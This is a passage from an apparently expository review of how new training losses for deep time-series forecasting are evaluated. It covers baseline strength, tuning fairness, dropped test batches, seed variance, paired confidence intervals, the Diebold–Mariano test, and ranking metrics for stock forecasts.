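Ding and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training one backbone, CFPT, with twelve losses. The table shows test MSE for seven of them, averaged over the four horizons. KMB-DF is the loss from *Deep Time-series Forecasting Needs Kernelized Moment Balancing*.

| Training loss | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ECL |
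|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.378 | 0.271 | 0.436 | 0.372 | 0.165 |
| FreDF | 0.376 | 0.271 | 0.434 | 0.368 | 0.166 |
| Time-o1 | 0.378 | 0.271 | 0.430 | 0.367 | 0.165 |
| QDF | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.434 | 0.367 | 0.164 |
| DBLoss | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.432 | 0.366 | 0.162 |
| KMB-DF | 0.372 | 0.267 | 0.426 | 0.364 | 0.163 |
| CvLoss | 0.372 | 0.266 | 0.432 | 0.361 | 0.162 |

The best loss on each dataset beats MSE by 1.6% to 3.0%. QDF learns its matrix on held-out data, yet DBLoss, which has no trained parameters, matches or beats it on all five datasets. This is evidence that gains of this size don't require a learned loss. The comparison doesn't include CP Loss or plain MAE training, the simplest alternative to MSE.

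### The baseline can matter more than the loss

Published errors for the same backbone, trained with MSE on the same data, differ by more than the errors from different losses do. For iTransformer on ECL, Qiu and colleagues report an error of 0.163. Ding and colleagues report 0.178 in their main comparison and 0.220 in another, which uses a different benchmark library. The settings differ, but someone reading a single table can't see how much the error changes with them.

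CvLoss lowers the error from 0.220 to 0.201, a gain of 8.6%, but that is still worse than the 0.178 that MSE training reaches elsewhere in the same paper. On Traffic, it lowers iTransformer's error by 17.7%, from 0.588 to 0.484, but MSE training reaches 0.428 in the main comparison. Such gains show that a loss can partly make up for poor settings, but not that it would help a well-tuned model.

The same loss can lower a forecaster's error under one set of settings and raise it under another. Qiu and colleagues found that DBLoss reduced iTransformer's error on ECL from 0.163 to 0.160. Ding and colleagues tested DBLoss with a weaker baseline and found that the error rose from 0.220 to 0.226.

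Some of CP Loss's largest gains may also depend on the baseline. On ETTm2 it lowered DLinear's MSE from 0.283 to 0.258, but Qiu and colleagues report 0.259 for DLinear trained with MSE. QDF lowered TQNet's error on ECL from 0.175 to 0.165, but Ding and colleagues also report 0.165 with MSE training. Both of those MSE results were stable across seeds, so repeating a run with new seeds won't reveal a weak baseline. It helps to check the baseline against the best published result for the same backbone and history length before testing a new loss.

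Copying errors are another reason to rerun baselines. In Kudrat and colleagues' results, DLinear and TimesNet, two very different networks, have identical MSE and MAE on ETTh1 at three of the four horizons. One network's numbers are probably wrong, and Zha and colleagues' baseline averages match those numbers. Ding and colleagues list one case in which CvLoss made MAE worse, from 0.434 to 0.438 with TQNet on ETTh1. Their detailed results give 0.438 as the MSE and 0.430 as the MAE, so they evidently swapped the two columns in the summary, and CvLoss was actually an improvement.

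### Equal tuning

Ding and colleagues argue that their comparison favors the baselines. They kept each backbone's published settings and tuned only two numbers for CvLoss, both on validation data. But they ran this search on every dataset and ran no new trials for the baseline. Someone who runs 20 trials to tune a loss module should also run 20 to tune the baseline's learning rate, dropout and stopping point.

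Qiu and colleagues plotted iTransformer's training and test MSE during training on four datasets. The version trained with MSE had lower training error but higher test error than the version trained with DBLoss, so DBLoss evidently helped by reducing overfitting. Other forms of regularization, such as more dropout or earlier stopping, might have achieved some of the same benefit with plain MSE.

Tuning also favors settings that did well by chance. Ding and colleagues list test results for eleven values of $\alpha$, the weight on their penalty. With the TimeBridge backbone on ECL, changing $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.002 lowered test MSE from 0.161 to 0.156, or about 3%. The two training losses are nearly identical, so most of that drop is probably chance. If chance moves each result by about 1% (one standard deviation), the best of eleven equally good settings will look about 1.6% better than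 average.

This advantage stays in the reported error if the tuning uses the test data, as it did in Sun and colleagues' comparison of window lengths. Zha and colleagues chose five scales for CP Loss after trying one through five on two datasets, but they don't say whether they used validation or test data. The same question is worth asking about any paper whose ablation study and main results use the same datasets.

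### Dropping the last batch

Evaluation code processes test windows in batches, and some widely used code discards the last batch if it isn't full. ETTh1 has 2,881 test windows, so a batch size of 32 discards only the last window, while a batch size of 512 discards the last 321, or 11% of the test. Two models evaluated with different batch sizes would then be scored on different windows. Because the windows are in chronological order, the discarded ones are the latest, which may be the hardest to forecast.

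The fix is to set `drop_last=False` for the test data and check that every method is scored on the same number of windows. Ding and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both did this. Zha and colleagues say only that they followed the standard protocol of earlier work.

### Seeds

A random seed determines the backbone's starting weights and the order of the training batches. *CMamba* (2024), which introduces a forecasting model of that name, reports results over three seeds, enough for a rough idea of how much they vary. On ETTm1 at 336 steps, the MSE was 0.390 with a standard deviation of 0.005, or 1.3% of the MSE. On ECL at 96 steps, the standard deviation rounded to zero. A 1% gain would therefore mean little in the first case but could be convincing in the second.

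*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) found that seeds explained at most 0.04% of the variance across 918 experiments, while the choice of architecture explained nearly all of it. Seeds can still matter when comparing losses, because 0.04% of the variance corresponds to 2% of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of errors across architectures were half the average error, seeds could move an individual result by 1% of the average error, as large as many of the gains in this literature.

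It's best to train both versions with the same seeds and analyze the differences. For each seed, subtract the new method's error from the baseline's. With $n$ seeds, an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of the differences $s_d$, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five and 2.45 for seven. Some of the luck in a seed affects both versions and cancels in the subtraction. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1% of the error, three seeds can detect only gains above about 2.5%. Five seeds can detect 1.2% and seven 0.9%. Three seeds would therefore be too few for CP Loss's median MSE gain of 2.2%.

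Ding and colleagues used this approach with seven seeds on ECL and Weather. In 27 of 40 comparisons, the two methods' ranges didn't overlap. In 11 of the other 13, the paired intervals excluded zero. On Weather at 720 steps with TQNet, the gain was 0.0004 with an interval from −0.0001 to 0.0009, and they call that result inconclusive. The median gain over all 40 comparisons was 1.66%.

They sensibly don't combine the 40 comparisons into one significance test, because the comparisons aren't independent. MSE and MAE come from the same runs, and different horizons use the same data. The same caution applies to claims such as "better in 111 of 114 cases" in their summary. That count shows that the gain is consistent, but it is much weaker evidence than 114 separate experiments would be.

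### Whether the gain would last beyond the test period

Repeated seeds all use the same test stretch. They show whether the gain survives another training run, but not whether it would survive another few months of data. The Diebold–Mariano test addresses this second kind of uncertainty. It takes two sets of forecasts and calculates the difference $d_t$ between their errors for each test window $t$. Its statistic is

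$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k ,$$

where $n$ is now the number of windows, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ windows apart. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time in large samples.

Leaving out the covariances can make a chance difference look significant. Suppose the average difference is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1 and there are 2,000 windows. Treating the windows as independent gives a statistic of 4.5. But windows that start an hour apart cover almost the same future. If the 2,000 windows carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the statistic is 0.45, and the difference could easily be chance. For a horizon of $T$ steps, $K$ should be at least $T-1$, because windows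 that start up to $T-1$ steps apart overlap.

At long horizons, the standard benchmarks have too little data for this test to work well. ETTh1's test period is about 2,880 hours, which fits only four non-overlapping horizons of 720 hours, too few for any formula to give much certainty. The Weather dataset covers only 2020, and its last 20% runs from late October to the end of December, so a gain on that test could depend on a single autumn in Germany. Comparing the methods over several test periods, and retraining before each, would be more informative than adding a tenth seed.

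The test also treats the forecasts as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs. One way to include some of the variation across both windows and runs is to average $d_t$ over the seeds for each window before computing the statistic, and to report the interval across seeds separately.

Some benchmarks can't show whether one loss is better than another. Ding and colleagues leave out the exchange-rate dataset because its series are close to random walks, so repeating the last value is about as good as any deep forecaster. Adding this naive forecast to every results table takes little work and shows whether there was anything to learn from the data.

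### When a low average error isn't enough

Even a well-tested gain in MSE can be useless for a particular decision. An investor choosing between two stocks needs to know which will do better. In the following example, two forecasts have the same MSE but only one ranks the stocks correctly.

| | Stock 1 | Stock 2 | MSE | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual return (%) | 1 | 2 | | Stock 2 |
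| Forecast C | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stock 2 |
| Forecast D | 2 | 1 | 1 | Stock 1 |

Wan and colleagues prove that this can happen with any loss that scores each series separately and adds up the results. In their example, two stocks have normally distributed returns and forecasts, all with a variance of 1. Each forecast has a correlation $r = 0.3$ with its own stock's return, which fixes the expected squared error at 1.40. The covariance $g$ between each forecast and the other stock's return can still vary. The expected correlation between forecasts and returns across the two stocks is

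$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r-g).$$

It is 0.371 for $g = -0.25$ and 0.032 for $g = 0.25$. The two forecasters have the same MSE, although one is much better at choosing between the stocks.

A backbone trained with MSE would rank the stocks as well as the available information allows if it learned the exact mean of each return. But imperfect backbones with similar MSE can rank the stocks differently, and MSE training doesn't select for the better ranking.

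Wan and colleagues also saw poor rankings in their forecasts of real stock returns. The forecasts were nearly flat too, but that alone wasn't a fault. If the predictable part of the returns has a hundredth of the variance of the noise, no forecast can have a correlation above about 0.1 with the outcome, and the forecast with the lowest MSE has only about a tenth of the standard deviation of the actual returns. Trading volume for the same stocks is much easier to predict, and forecasts of it mostly didn't have this problem.

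Their remedy, Calibrank, is the mix of correlation and squared error mentioned earlier. It nearly tripled the correlation across stocks and improved it for every model they tested. An evaluation that reported only MSE would have missed most of the benefit.

For their ranking metric, Wan and colleagues compute the correlation across stocks within each hour and then average over the hours. Pooling all stocks and hours would mix in changes over time, which don't help an investor choose between stocks at a given moment. MSE is also a poor guide to which stocks the model forecasts best when noise varies a lot between stocks, because the stocks with the highest MSE may just be the noisiest.

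Someone who needs a ranking should choose this correlation as a fixed metric before training and report it alongside MSE for all five runs. A learned loss could be worth using for its ranking even if it doesn't improve MSE, and it could also make the ranking worse while improving MSE.
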